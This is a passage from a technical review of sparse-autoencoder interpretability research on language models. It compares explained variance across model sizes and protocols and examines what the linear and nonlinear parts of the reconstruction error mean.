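A natural explanation for OpenAI's result is that larger models know about more things, most of them rare. The frequency derivation shows that this could produce both the higher error and the worse exponent. Suppose that feature frequencies follow the same law in two models, with a = 0.2, but the small model represents only the million most common features and the large one represents a billion. The unexplained share of the variance would then be:

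| Latents | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| 100,000 | 3.5% | 7.6% |

The large model has a higher error at both widths, and its error falls by less as the dictionary grows. To reach an error of 3.5%, it would need about 2.1 million latents, 21 times as many as the small model.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests the premise that larger models learn rarer things. It begins with a theoretical model of a small network that learns many simple tasks at once. The best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task. A wider network keeps the same features and adds ones of lower utility, mostly from rare or complex tasks. This closely parallels the frequency derivation for SAEs. If both the subject model and the SAE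 favour common features, enlarging only the subject model adds rare features that the SAE has no latents for.

The experiments also suggest why small networks fail on rare tasks even with unlimited training. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented enough examples at once to keep its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task each time, but updates for common tasks erased it before the next batch of examples. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weaker and the networks kept enough of the rare task to build on.

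To check this in language models, the researchers trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus two artificial tasks. One was to compare two tokens by a hidden ordering, and the other was modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with arbitrary tokens standing for numbers. Both tasks are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, so they could control how often each model saw them, from about 8 times in 1,000 down to 2 times in 100 million.

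Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and could also solve examples they hadn't seen in training. Their activations also contained more of the relevant features. For example, the token ordering in the comparison task lay along a single direction in the residual stream, and was clearer in larger models. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between model size and knowledge, because Huang and colleagues set the frequencies themselves.

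However, the study supports only part of the explanation. It trained no SAEs, so it doesn't show that rare features cause the extra reconstruction error. It covers two artificial tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that they haven't verified the effect in larger models or at extreme frequencies. If each rare feature is active on one token in a million, explaining the gap of 5.3 percentage points between the two Qwen3 models would also take about 53,000 of them, because even a strong one accounts for only about a millionth of the variance.

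An alternative to the rarity explanation is that larger models have more features active on a typical token, so holding k at 32 would restrict their SAEs more severely. In OpenAI's joint law for a single model, lowering k from 128 to 32 raises the error at every width in the table and reduces the exponent from 0.22 to 0.16. Moving to a larger subject model also raises the error and reduces the exponent. Larger models' activations might also have more dimensions or more curvature, which would slow the gains from width, as Zaher and colleagues found for artificial manifolds.

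Repeating OpenAI's comparison at several values of k would help separate these explanations. If the difference between models mostly disappears when larger ones have more active latents, the number of features per token is the more likely cause. Training SAEs on models like those of Huang and colleagues would test the role of rarity more directly, because the rare features and their frequencies are already known. One could then measure how much of a larger model's extra error falls on tokens where those features are active, and how wide a dictionary must be before it has a separate latent for each rare feature.

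## Comparing explained fractions between small and large models

Whether a larger model is harder to explain depends partly on what counts as the same amount of explanation. Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. A study that made each dictionary's width proportional to the size of the model's activations could find a higher explained fraction for the larger model without contradicting this result.

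### What to hold fixed

Comparisons between small and large models should always use the same formula, point within the layer, test text and passage length. Passage length matters because, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in *Gemma Scope* (2024), reconstruction error starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. The mix of text matters too. Among the kinds of text they tested, their SAEs harmed predictions most on multilingual text from the European Parliament and least on mathematics problems.

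The other choices depend on what the comparison is for.

| What to match | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Dictionary width | How well a list of a given length describes each model |
| Width divided by the number of entries in an activation | Whether the latents needed grow faster than the activation |
| L0 | How much a reader learns from a given number of latents per token |
| L0 divided by the number of entries | How far each activation can be compressed |
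| Relative depth | How models compare at roughly the same stage of processing |
| SAE training tokens | What a given amount of data buys |
| SAE compute as a share of pretraining compute | What a developer gets by spending a fixed share of its budget on interpretation |

Matching layers by relative depth assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same share of layers in small and large models, which may be wrong. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, but those on the next few did worse. If this drop happens after a fixed number of layers, the same relative depth could fall before it in one model and after it in another. Plotting scores over all layers is therefore safer than comparing one pair of layers.

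An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose activations have 1,000 entries in a small model and 4,000 in a large one. With the same L0 and fully trained SAEs, the share of variance unexplained at n latents is:

- small model: 0.30·(n/32,000)^(−0.2)
- large model: 0.33·(n/32,000)^(−0.15)

Suppose also that the large model took 4,096 times as much compute to train. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to latents × entries × tokens, and the number of tokens needed grows as n^0.65, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4.

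| What to match | Latents, small model | Latents, large model | Explained, small model | Explained, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 32,000 | 32,000 | 70% | 67% |
| Width per entry | 32,000 | 128,000 | 70% | 73% |
| Share of pretraining compute | 32,000 | 2.1 million | 70% | 82% |

The large model is harder to explain at equal width but easier by the other two standards. If we instead fix the score and compare the latents needed, the result depends on the score. The large model needs fewer latents per entry than the small one to reach 70% (15 versus 32) but more to reach 85% (about 1,530 versus 1,020).

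Koriagin and colleagues compared Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B using dictionaries of equal width. The larger model's activations have twice as many entries (4,096 against 2,048), so its dictionary was half as wide relative to its activations. Doubling the dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2.2 percentage points. If Qwen3-8B gained the same, matching the relative widths would narrow the 5.3-point gap between the Qwen models but not close it.

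### Published SAEs for models of different sizes

Few published results allow a comparison this careful. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for two whole families of open models, Gemma 2 in Gemma Scope and Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

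| Source | Subject models | Protocol | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Middle layer; 1M, 4M and 34M latents; L0 under 300 | At least 65% at each width |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Matched at 131k latents, half depth and 8 billion training tokens; L0 varies | Charts only |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Matched at four relative depths, four widths and three L0 targets | Chart for the 1B model only |
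| Koriagin and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B | Middle layers; 32k latents; k = 32 | 79.6%, 74.3% |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | 16k and 65k latents; several L0 targets | Charts |
| *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, 2026 | Pythia: 70M, 160M, 410M | Middle layers; 32 latents per entry; k = 8; 10 million training tokens | 81.0%, 90.7%, 96.1% |

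Gemma Scope 2 comes closest to providing matching SAEs across model sizes. For each of the five base models, it has residual-stream SAEs at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, with 16k, 64k, 256k or 1 million latents and a target L0 of 10, 50 or 150. That makes 240 SAEs. The training penalty pushes each SAE towards its target L0, so SAEs with the same target should have nearly equal L0 across model sizes. McDougall and colleagues also trained one combination of width and L0 with several random seeds, so a user can check whether models differ more than training runs do.

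The set also allows some comparisons at the same relative width, meaning the number of latents per activation entry. Activations have 640 entries in the 270M model and 2,560 in the 4B model, so 16k latents on the first and 64k on the second both come to 25.6 per entry.

McDougall and colleagues chart SAE fidelity only for the 1B model, so readers have to compute the comparison between model sizes themselves. A good start would be to use their settings, which were 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. They also fine-tuned a few SAEs on the model's output, so a comparison of loss scores should exclude those SAEs or compare them only with SAEs fine-tuned the same way.

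**The original Gemma Scope** is harder to use because its widths mostly differ between models. The 27B model has SAEs at only one width, 131k, and three layers. At that width, SAEs can be matched by depth across the three models, using layer 12 of 26 in the 2B model, layer 20 of 42 in the 9B model and layer 22 of 46 in the 27B model. Each layer is exactly halfway through its model, counting from zero as Lieberum and colleagues do. These SAEs were all trained on 8 billion tokens. Their L0 values don't match because the training penalty had no L0 target, so a comparison has to interpolate between SAEs with different L0.

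Lieberum and colleagues' chart of loss increase by type of text also mixes the effects of model size and dictionary width, because it uses 65k latents for the 2B model and 131k for the 9B model.

Gemma Scope also suggests that conclusions about methods may not carry over from small models to larger ones. At the same L0, transcoders harmed Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs on MLP outputs did, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 small found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues list possible reasons, including that transcoders scale less well, that the SAE design used in Gemma Scope helps SAEs more than transcoders, and that one of the implementations has an error.

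The **Claude 3 Sonnet** result is the least informative about model size. Anthropic didn't disclose the number of parameters, and the explained fraction of "at least 65%" is a lower bound for three dictionaries whose widths differ by a factor of 32. About 2% of the latents in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The widest therefore had only about 11 times as many working latents as the narrowest.

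Even the relative width depends on a guess about the size of Sonnet's activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per entry if the activations have 12,000 entries, as GPT-3's do. If they have about 8,200, as in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the ratios are about 1.5 times higher.

OpenAI's fitted law gives about 75% for GPT-4 at 1 million latents and k = 256, but the 10-point difference from Sonnet's 65% could come from the layer studied or from how the SAEs were trained. Templeton and colleagues studied Sonnet's middle layer, while Gao and colleagues studied a layer much nearer the end of GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues also trained their SAEs with a penalty that shrinks reconstructions, and they chose the widest one's training length to get the lowest training loss for its compute budget, rather than training it to convergence.

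Comparing more models doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of size. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains SAEs on eight models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, but the models come from five families, so a trend across all eight would also reflect differences in architecture and training data. Only the Pythia, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models form pairs that differ mainly in size.

### Higher variance explained, worse predictions

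The Pythia comparison in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* shows how two scores can give opposite answers. Its author trained SAEs with 32 latents per entry on the middle layer of each model, and scored the loss as:

**score = 2 − L_spliced ÷ L_intact**

The score is 1 if splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it doubles the loss. The usual loss-recovered metric instead uses an ablated model as its baseline. Each cell lists the results for the 70M, 160M and 410M parameter models, in that order.

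| k | Variance explained | Loss score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.0% / 90.7% / 96.1% | 0.37 / 0.33 / 0.27 |
| 16 | 85.5% / 92.4% / 96.8% | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.53 |
| 32 | 89.1% / 93.8% / 97.4% | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.72 |
| 64 | 92.2% / 95.1% / 97.9% | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.81 |

At k = 8, the SAE for the largest model explained 96.1% of the variance, but splicing it in raised the loss by 73%. The SAE for the smallest model explained 81.0% and raised the loss by 63%.

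The rise in variance explained is large and consistent, but the fall in the loss score is much less certain. The confidence intervals for the three models overlap at every k, and from k = 32 the 410M model scores slightly higher than the 160M one. In a separate series of only the 70M and 410M models, the larger had the lower loss score at all six values of k, from 8 to 256. Those six comparisons share the same two models, layers and kind of text, so they aren't independent. The author trained each SAE only once and says that the results aren't evidence of a limit on interpretability.

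In the same series, the ranking of two models flips with the choice of protocol. To reach a loss score of 0.90 in the middle layers, the 70M model needed about 117 active latents and the 410M model 188, so the larger model was harder to describe by raw count. But its activations have twice as many entries, and the number of latents it needed was only 18% of the number of entries, compared with 23% for the smaller model.

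### Measurement effects that look like effects of size

Researchers need to rule out several other causes before attributing a difference in explained fraction to the subject models. The Pythia results contain signs of most of these causes.

SAEs for larger models usually have wider dictionaries, so training every SAE on the same number of tokens leaves the larger models' SAEs more undertrained. After 10 million training tokens at k = 8, only 15% of the latents in the 70M model's dictionary and 12% of those in the 410M model's fired on the test text.

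The SAEs in the Pythia log were later retrained with k = 32 on 100 million tokens. About 94% of latents then fired in both dictionaries, and the ranking reversed, with loss scores of 0.92 for the 410M model and 0.90 for the 70M model. At k = 8, where the original gap was widest, only the smaller model's SAE was retrained. Training it on five times as many tokens raised its score from 0.34 to 0.67, a gain three times as large as the original gap between the models. It is therefore unknown whether the gap would remain if both SAEs were fully trained.

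Researchers can train each SAE at two or more budgets and compare models only once the scores have stopped improving. The share of latents that fire is comparable only if researchers measure it on the same number of tokens. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens has about a 40% chance of firing in the Pythia log's test sample of 51,200 tokens, so it would often count as dead there. It would almost certainly fire in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used.

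The participation ratio, or effective number of directions, was 4.0 in the middle layer of the 70M model and 1.18 in that of the 410M model. The larger model's ratio implies that a single direction holds about 92% of the variance. In the smaller model, no direction can hold more than about 50%.

This could account for the whole rise in variance explained. If both SAEs at k = 8 reproduced the leading direction perfectly, the larger model's SAE explained only about half of the variance in all other directions, while the smaller model's explained at least 61%. To test this, researchers can remove the leading direction from both the activations and the reconstructions and recompute the scores. They should also try leaving out the first tokens of each passage, since a few very large activations can create such a direction by themselves.

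The squared error per token was 3.7 times as large in the 410M model as in the 70M model, but the variance was 18 times as large, so the share of variance unexplained fell. Relative error, which is the length of each token's error divided by the length of its activation, is more useful than raw error because the scale of activations differs between models. It averaged 0.51 in the 70M model, 0.49 in the 160M model and 0.57 in the 410M model. By this measure the largest model had the worst reconstructions, but the error didn't rise steadily with size.

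The relative error also shows that the 96.1% is a poor guide to how well the SAE reconstructs an ordinary token. An average relative error of 0.57 means that the SAE missed at least 33% (0.574²) of an activation's squared length, averaged over tokens, although it missed only 3.9% of the total variance. These figures are compatible only if a minority of tokens with very long activations dominate the total. Reporting both measures would reveal this in any model.

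Loss recovered uses the loss after ablation as a baseline. Ablation raises the loss by different amounts in different models, and in different parts of one model, so the same loss increase from substituting an interpretation can give different values of loss recovered. Researchers can check for this by comparing the raw loss increases and computing loss recovered against both zero and mean ablation. Raw increases aren't fully comparable between models either, because the same increase removes a larger share of a better model's compute-equivalent score.

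The score in the Pythia log has a similar problem because it divides by the intact loss, which is lower in better models. At k = 8, the loss rose by 63% in the 70M model and 73% in the 410M model. If the larger model's intact loss was more than about 14% below the smaller one's, its loss rose by less in absolute terms. The log contains ratios rather than raw losses, so readers can't check whether this was the case.

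SAEs for two models may also have been trained on different text. The medical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* led Gemma Scope's by about 15 to 20% in variance explained at every L0, on both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Neither set shrank its reconstructions much, so shrinkage can't account for the difference. An effect this large could easily hide a gap like the one between the two Qwen3 models.

A similar problem arises when one model is a base model and the other has been further trained as a chatbot. Lieberum and colleagues spliced SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version. These SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did, but the gap in explained variance was larger. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds features that barely affect next-token prediction. A comparison between sizes should therefore use only base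 models or only chat models.

### Models built to be interpretable

All the results so far come from interpreting ordinary models after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026) instead made interpretability part of the training. They trained models across about three orders of magnitude of compute, then a larger 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. They report that their models became more interpretable with scale.

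In an ordinary transformer, the final activation goes straight to the output layer, which computes a logit for each token. Madsen and colleagues insert a module that rewrites this activation as a sum of three parts:

- **known concepts**, from a library of over 33,000 that have labels, each with its own learned direction;
- **unknown concepts**, which also have learned directions but no labels, and of which Steerling-8B has three times as many;
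- **a remainder**, which is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce.

Because the output layer is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from these three parts. Training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, reproducing the rest of the activation with unknown concepts, and keeping the two kinds of concept from carrying the same information.

Madsen and colleagues tracked four metrics. For each, they fitted a curve to the smaller models' results and used it to predict the result for Steerling-8B.

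| Metric | What it measures | Predicted for 8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Error in predicting which labelled concepts occur in a chunk of text | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between the known and unknown parts | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the size of the logit contributions that comes from known and unknown concepts | 0.915 | 0.876 |
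| Known concept alignment (1 to 5, higher is better) | How well the tokens that a concept promotes match its label, as rated by a language model | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute, both in standard models that predict the next token and in diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens. Compute alone accounted for only 50 to 75% of the variation between the smaller models. Using separate terms for parameters and training tokens raised this to 62–94%. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, and alignment mainly with tokens, so two models with the same training compute can rank differently on different metrics.

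The independence loss is the least predictable of the four metrics. Steerling-8B did better than predicted from its compute, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted from its parameter and token counts. The comparison also depends on when the loss is measured. The loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose to about 2.7 in the final third, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavier masking and less use of the true concept labels. With that loss, the model would have done worse than both predictions.

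None of the four metrics is an explained fraction in the sense used for SAEs. Concept contribution comes closest. For a given token it is:

**(|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)**

Here each term is that part's contribution to the token's logit. Unknown concepts count as much as known ones, although nobody has said what they mean. Contributions of opposite sign add to the total instead of cancelling. If known concepts add 5 to a logit, unknown ones subtract 4.5 and the remainder adds 0.5, the metric is 95%, even though the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 1. Madsen and colleagues point out that removing the remainder from the model would raise the metric to 100% by construction. They kept it because the model predicted text noticeably worse without it.

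The concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it has no baseline. The loss is averaged over all 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a typical chunk contained 10 of them, predicting a probability of 0.03% for every concept would give a loss of about 0.0028. The independence loss depends on the scale of the representations, so halving both the known and unknown parts would make it 16 times smaller without changing their relative overlap. The alignment score covers only the labelled concepts and doesn't measure how much of the model they account for.

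Madsen and colleagues used the same concept library for every model, so the concept module's share of the parameters fell from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B. They say this made the smallest models worse at predicting text. It could also have worsened those models' interpretability metrics, which would exaggerate the improvement with size.

The metrics also cover only the last step of the computation, from the final activation to the logits. The earlier layers work out which concepts are present, but how they do so remains unexplained. Researchers usually apply SAEs to these earlier layers. Madsen and colleagues trained comparable models with and without the concept module, so fitting SAEs to the middle layers of both would show whether the module makes the rest of the network easier to explain, and whether any benefit grows with model size.

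## Examining what stays unexplained

An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained may have missed thousands of rare concepts that a wider dictionary would learn, or something that no sparse dictionary can represent. The size of the error doesn't distinguish these cases, so Engels and colleagues studied the error vectors and found that a linear map could predict much of them from the SAE's input activation.

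### Splitting the error in two

Their procedure needs only existing SAEs and ordinary linear regression.

1. Run text through the subject model and save the activations x at one layer. Engels and colleagues used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which left about 247,000 activations.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of each, e = x − x̂.
3. Find the linear map (a matrix plus a constant) that best predicts e from x. They fitted it on 150,000 activations and scored it on the other 97,000, because a map with 3,584 inputs can fit chance patterns in a small sample.
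4. Call the map's prediction the **linear error**, and the rest of e the **nonlinear error**.
5. Add the linear error to the reconstruction and compute the FVU of the sum. This gives the nonlinear error's share of the variance. Subtracting it from the SAE's ordinary FVU gives the linear error's share.
6. Repeat with wider SAEs at the same L0.

A linear map can predict some SAE errors but not others. Suppose activations have two entries, each representing one concept, and the SAE has a latent for only the first. Its error is (0, 2) on the activation (3, 2) and (0, 5) on (1, 5). A linear map that copies the second entry and sets the first to zero predicts these errors perfectly.

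Now suppose that the latent for the first concept fires only when the concept's strength is above 2. At strengths of 0, 1 and 3, the error in the first entry is 0, 1 and 0. If the three strengths are equally common, the best straight line accounts for less than 4% of the variance in this error. The SAE has a latent for the concept, but that latent's threshold causes the error.

Shrinkage could also make errors linearly predictable, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the map only corrected for shrinkage, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activations. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5, so the map does more than correct for shrinkage.

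Engels and colleagues average the explained share over the entries of the activation, as formula C does, so their figures could differ from those formula A would give.

### The remainder in Gemma 2 9B

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 closest to 60. With W as the dictionary width, the ordinary FVU followed:

**FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·W^(−0.317)**

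The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 for all widths from 16,384 to about a million. The unexplained remainder therefore has three parts. The first falls with width and represents features the SAE hasn't yet learned. The second is linear error that remains however wide the dictionary is, and it equals the gap of about 0.064 between the floor of 0.186 and the nonlinear error. The third is the nonlinear error itself.

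| Dictionary width | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider removes about three-quarters of the error from absent features. According to the fit, it removes none of the other error, so nonlinear error's share of all unexplained error rises from 39% to 56%.

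The lasting linear error is the least certain of the three because it depends on a fitted floor. If the FVU at a million latents had been 0.005 lower, a curve through the three widths in the table would have a floor of 0.160 instead of 0.186, and the lasting linear error would be 0.038 instead of 0.064. The actual fit used seven widths, which makes it less sensitive to any one value, but the L0 values were only approximately equal across those widths.

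### Do the two parts differ in kind?

Regression splits any error into a predictable and an unpredictable part, even if both have the same cause. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the two parts in several ways.

At layer 20, a linear probe on the activation explained 86 to 95% of the variation in squared error between tokens. Except in the first few layers, the token's identity, the number of active latents, the model's loss and the activation's length were all much worse predictors.

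Missing concepts would produce this pattern. Suppose an SAE lacks latents for two concepts whose directions are at right angles. When present, the first always has strength 2 and the second always has strength 3. The squared error is then 0 if neither is present, 4 if only the first is, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. Adding twice the first concept's strength to three times the second's gives exactly these values, so a linear probe can predict the squared error perfectly.

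Researchers can apply the same test separately to the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. Across 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than the size of the linear error. This suggests that missing concepts make up less of the nonlinear error.

Wide SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as narrow ones. Multiplying a narrow SAE's squared errors by a constant predicted a wider SAE's errors well, although less well when the widths were further apart. On individual tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary widened, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. The flat average of 0.122 therefore doesn't come from large improvements on some tokens cancelling losses on others. A developer can also use a narrow SAE's errors to estimate where a wider SAE will fail before training the wider one.

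Next, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part. Written descriptions of the latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher for the linear part. Both differences are consistent with the linear part containing more unlearned concepts, but they are small. The SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, which suggests that this part has some structure, although noise confined to a few directions could give a similar figure.

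Finally, they added each part of the error back to the spliced-in reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, perhaps slightly more for the linear error, so the nonlinear error also contributes to the performance loss.

It is less clear why restoring the error helps. The error could contain information that later layers need, or restoring it could bring the activation closer to those the later layers received in training. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, gives some evidence for the first explanation. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb to follow text such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". When they replaced the SAE errors with those from a matching prompt about one girl,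 the model shifted towards the singular verb. Making the activations more typical wouldn't by itself explain a shift towards a particular answer. The researchers did not separate linear from nonlinear error, so either part could contain the information about grammatical number.

### Could the nonlinear error be missing concepts after all?

To check their method, Engels and colleagues needed activations whose components they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations, because each reconstruction is an exact sum of known directions. They then hid some of the latents to imitate a narrower dictionary, and added two types of noise. Noise in the activations represented structure that the SAE can't represent, and noise in the reconstructions represented errors that the SAE introduces.

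| | Correlation with lasting linear error | Correlation with nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to reconstructions | 0.10 | 0.90 |

On this data, the nonlinear error mostly measured error that the SAE had introduced. The method failed on activations built from random vectors, where the nonlinear error rose and then fell in a parabola as Engels and colleagues hid more of the vectors.

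A short calculation can account for the parabola. Suppose hidden concepts make up a share f of the variance, and that hidden and learned concepts are independent and spread evenly over the same directions. The best linear prediction of the hidden part is then f times the activation. This leaves f(1 − f) of the total variance unpredicted, which is zero when f is 0 or 1 and largest when f is one half. The unpredicted variance counts as nonlinear error, although it comes entirely from ordinary concepts that the dictionary lacks.

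For Gemma 2 9B, this formula would give a nonlinear error of 0.214 at 16,384 latents and 0.171 at a million. The measured error is 0.122 at both widths. Because it is lower than predicted and doesn't fall with width, the missing concepts must lie at least partly in directions of their own. But some of the error could still come from concepts whose directions overlap too much with learned ones for a linear map to separate them, so there isn't enough evidence to attribute all of it to the SAE.

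### Signals that are present on most tokens

The lasting linear error needs a different explanation, because a wide enough dictionary should have learned any rare, simple concept. The error may come from dense signals, which are present on a large share of tokens. An SAE limited to 60 active latents must use one of them each time it represents such a signal. If the signal contributes only 0.1% of the variance, using that latent for something else may reduce the error more.

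Sixty-four signals of this size would account for the whole 0.064. A linear map could recover them all if each had its own direction. Widening the dictionary wouldn't help, because it would add latents without increasing the number active at once. A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors* made a similar suggestion about weak signals that span several dimensions, which an SAE needs several latents to represent, for little gain.

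Dense signals do exist in at least one model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents active on more than 10% of tokens are accidents of training, as many researchers had suspected. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the activations all directions spanned by its dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

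Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can go either way. Some of these quantities had recognisable roles:

- position within a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text;
- the uncertainty of the model's next prediction;
- the first letter of the next token;
- the part of speech of the current token.

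The SAEs had learned these signals, so the reconstructions were missing something else. The result makes it plausible that SAEs leave out weaker dense signals, but Sun and colleagues did not look for them in the reconstruction error.

Allowing more active latents would make room for dense signals, but it has drawbacks. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, began to learn many dense latents when k, the number of latents active at once, was about 256, and far more when it was 512. At 512, widening the dictionary reduced the error much less than at smaller values of k, and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues compare such an SAE to principal components.

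### Attempts to shrink the remainder

Engels and colleagues tried two remedies. The first tests whether the encoder is at fault, since a dictionary may contain the right directions while the encoder chooses the wrong ones. They kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that builds up a set of latents for each activation step by step. It used the same number of latents as the original SAE. The fit became:

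**FVU = 0.136 + 2.342·W^(−0.272)**

The reported reduction in FVU is 3 to 5%, although the two fitted curves imply a larger reduction for the widest dictionary, from 0.219 to 0.190. The nonlinear error fell only from 0.122 to 0.117, so a poor encoder seems to explain little of that error, unless a more thorough search than gradient pursuit would find much better combinations of features.

The lasting linear error fell much more, from 0.064 to 0.019, but nearly half of this drop comes from extending the curves to unlimited width. At a million latents, the total linear error fell only from 0.097 to 0.073. Engels and colleagues suggest that pursuit mainly corrects easy errors such as shrinkage.

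The second remedy uses SAEs from other parts of the model. Engels and colleagues predicted the error at layer 20 from the SAE reconstructions of the previous residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. Each reconstruction predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. Researchers who trace circuits could use this to attribute part of an error node to earlier latents, though most of the error would still have no interpretation.

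The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is computed by subtracting the reconstruction and the linear error from the activation.

Training on narrower text reduces a different part of the remainder, the linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* applies the same split to its medical SAEs and reports less linear error than for SAEs trained on broad text, leaving a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder. We would expect this if much of the linear error consists of unlearned concepts, since medical text contains fewer concepts for the same number of latents to cover.

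Another approach represents the densest signal outside the dictionary. In many models, this signal is the main direction of variance, and it comes from a few very large activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that ordinary SAEs spread this direction over 38 to 106 latents, whose components in other directions have to cancel out. The paper proposes removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

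In Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The correction reduced that unexplained share by 33.9%, to about 22%. In the other models tested, it reduced the corresponding error by only 0.8 to 4.9%. In GPT-2, starting one latent along the main direction without removing that direction from the data raised the error outside it from 0.149 to 0.165.

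Engels and colleagues suggest a more general version, which adds a small set of always-active directions to the sparse latents. If dense signals cause the lasting linear error, this should remove most of it. Explaining those signals would still require finding out what each of the few dozen extra numbers per token means, as Sun and colleagues did for some dense latents.

### Telling the explanations apart

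The tests so far rule out few of the candidate explanations completely, and several may be true at once.

| Candidate | Where it should appear | What should reduce it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts not yet learned | Mostly linear error | Wider dictionaries, more training text | Linear error falls with width |
| Dense signals | Lasting linear error | More active latents, or a few always-active directions | Dense signals exist, but nobody has traced them to the error |
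| Curved features | Either part | Dictionaries whose units can be curves or surfaces | Mostly from artificial data |
| Noise in the activations | Mostly linear error | Nothing, but removing it should hardly affect the loss | Both parts of the error affect the loss |
| Poor choice of latents by the encoder | Nonlinear error | A better search with the same dictionary | Gradient pursuit removed very little |
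| Wrong directions, or too few active latents | Nonlinear error | A different SAE design, or a higher L0 | Nonlinear error falls as L0 rises |

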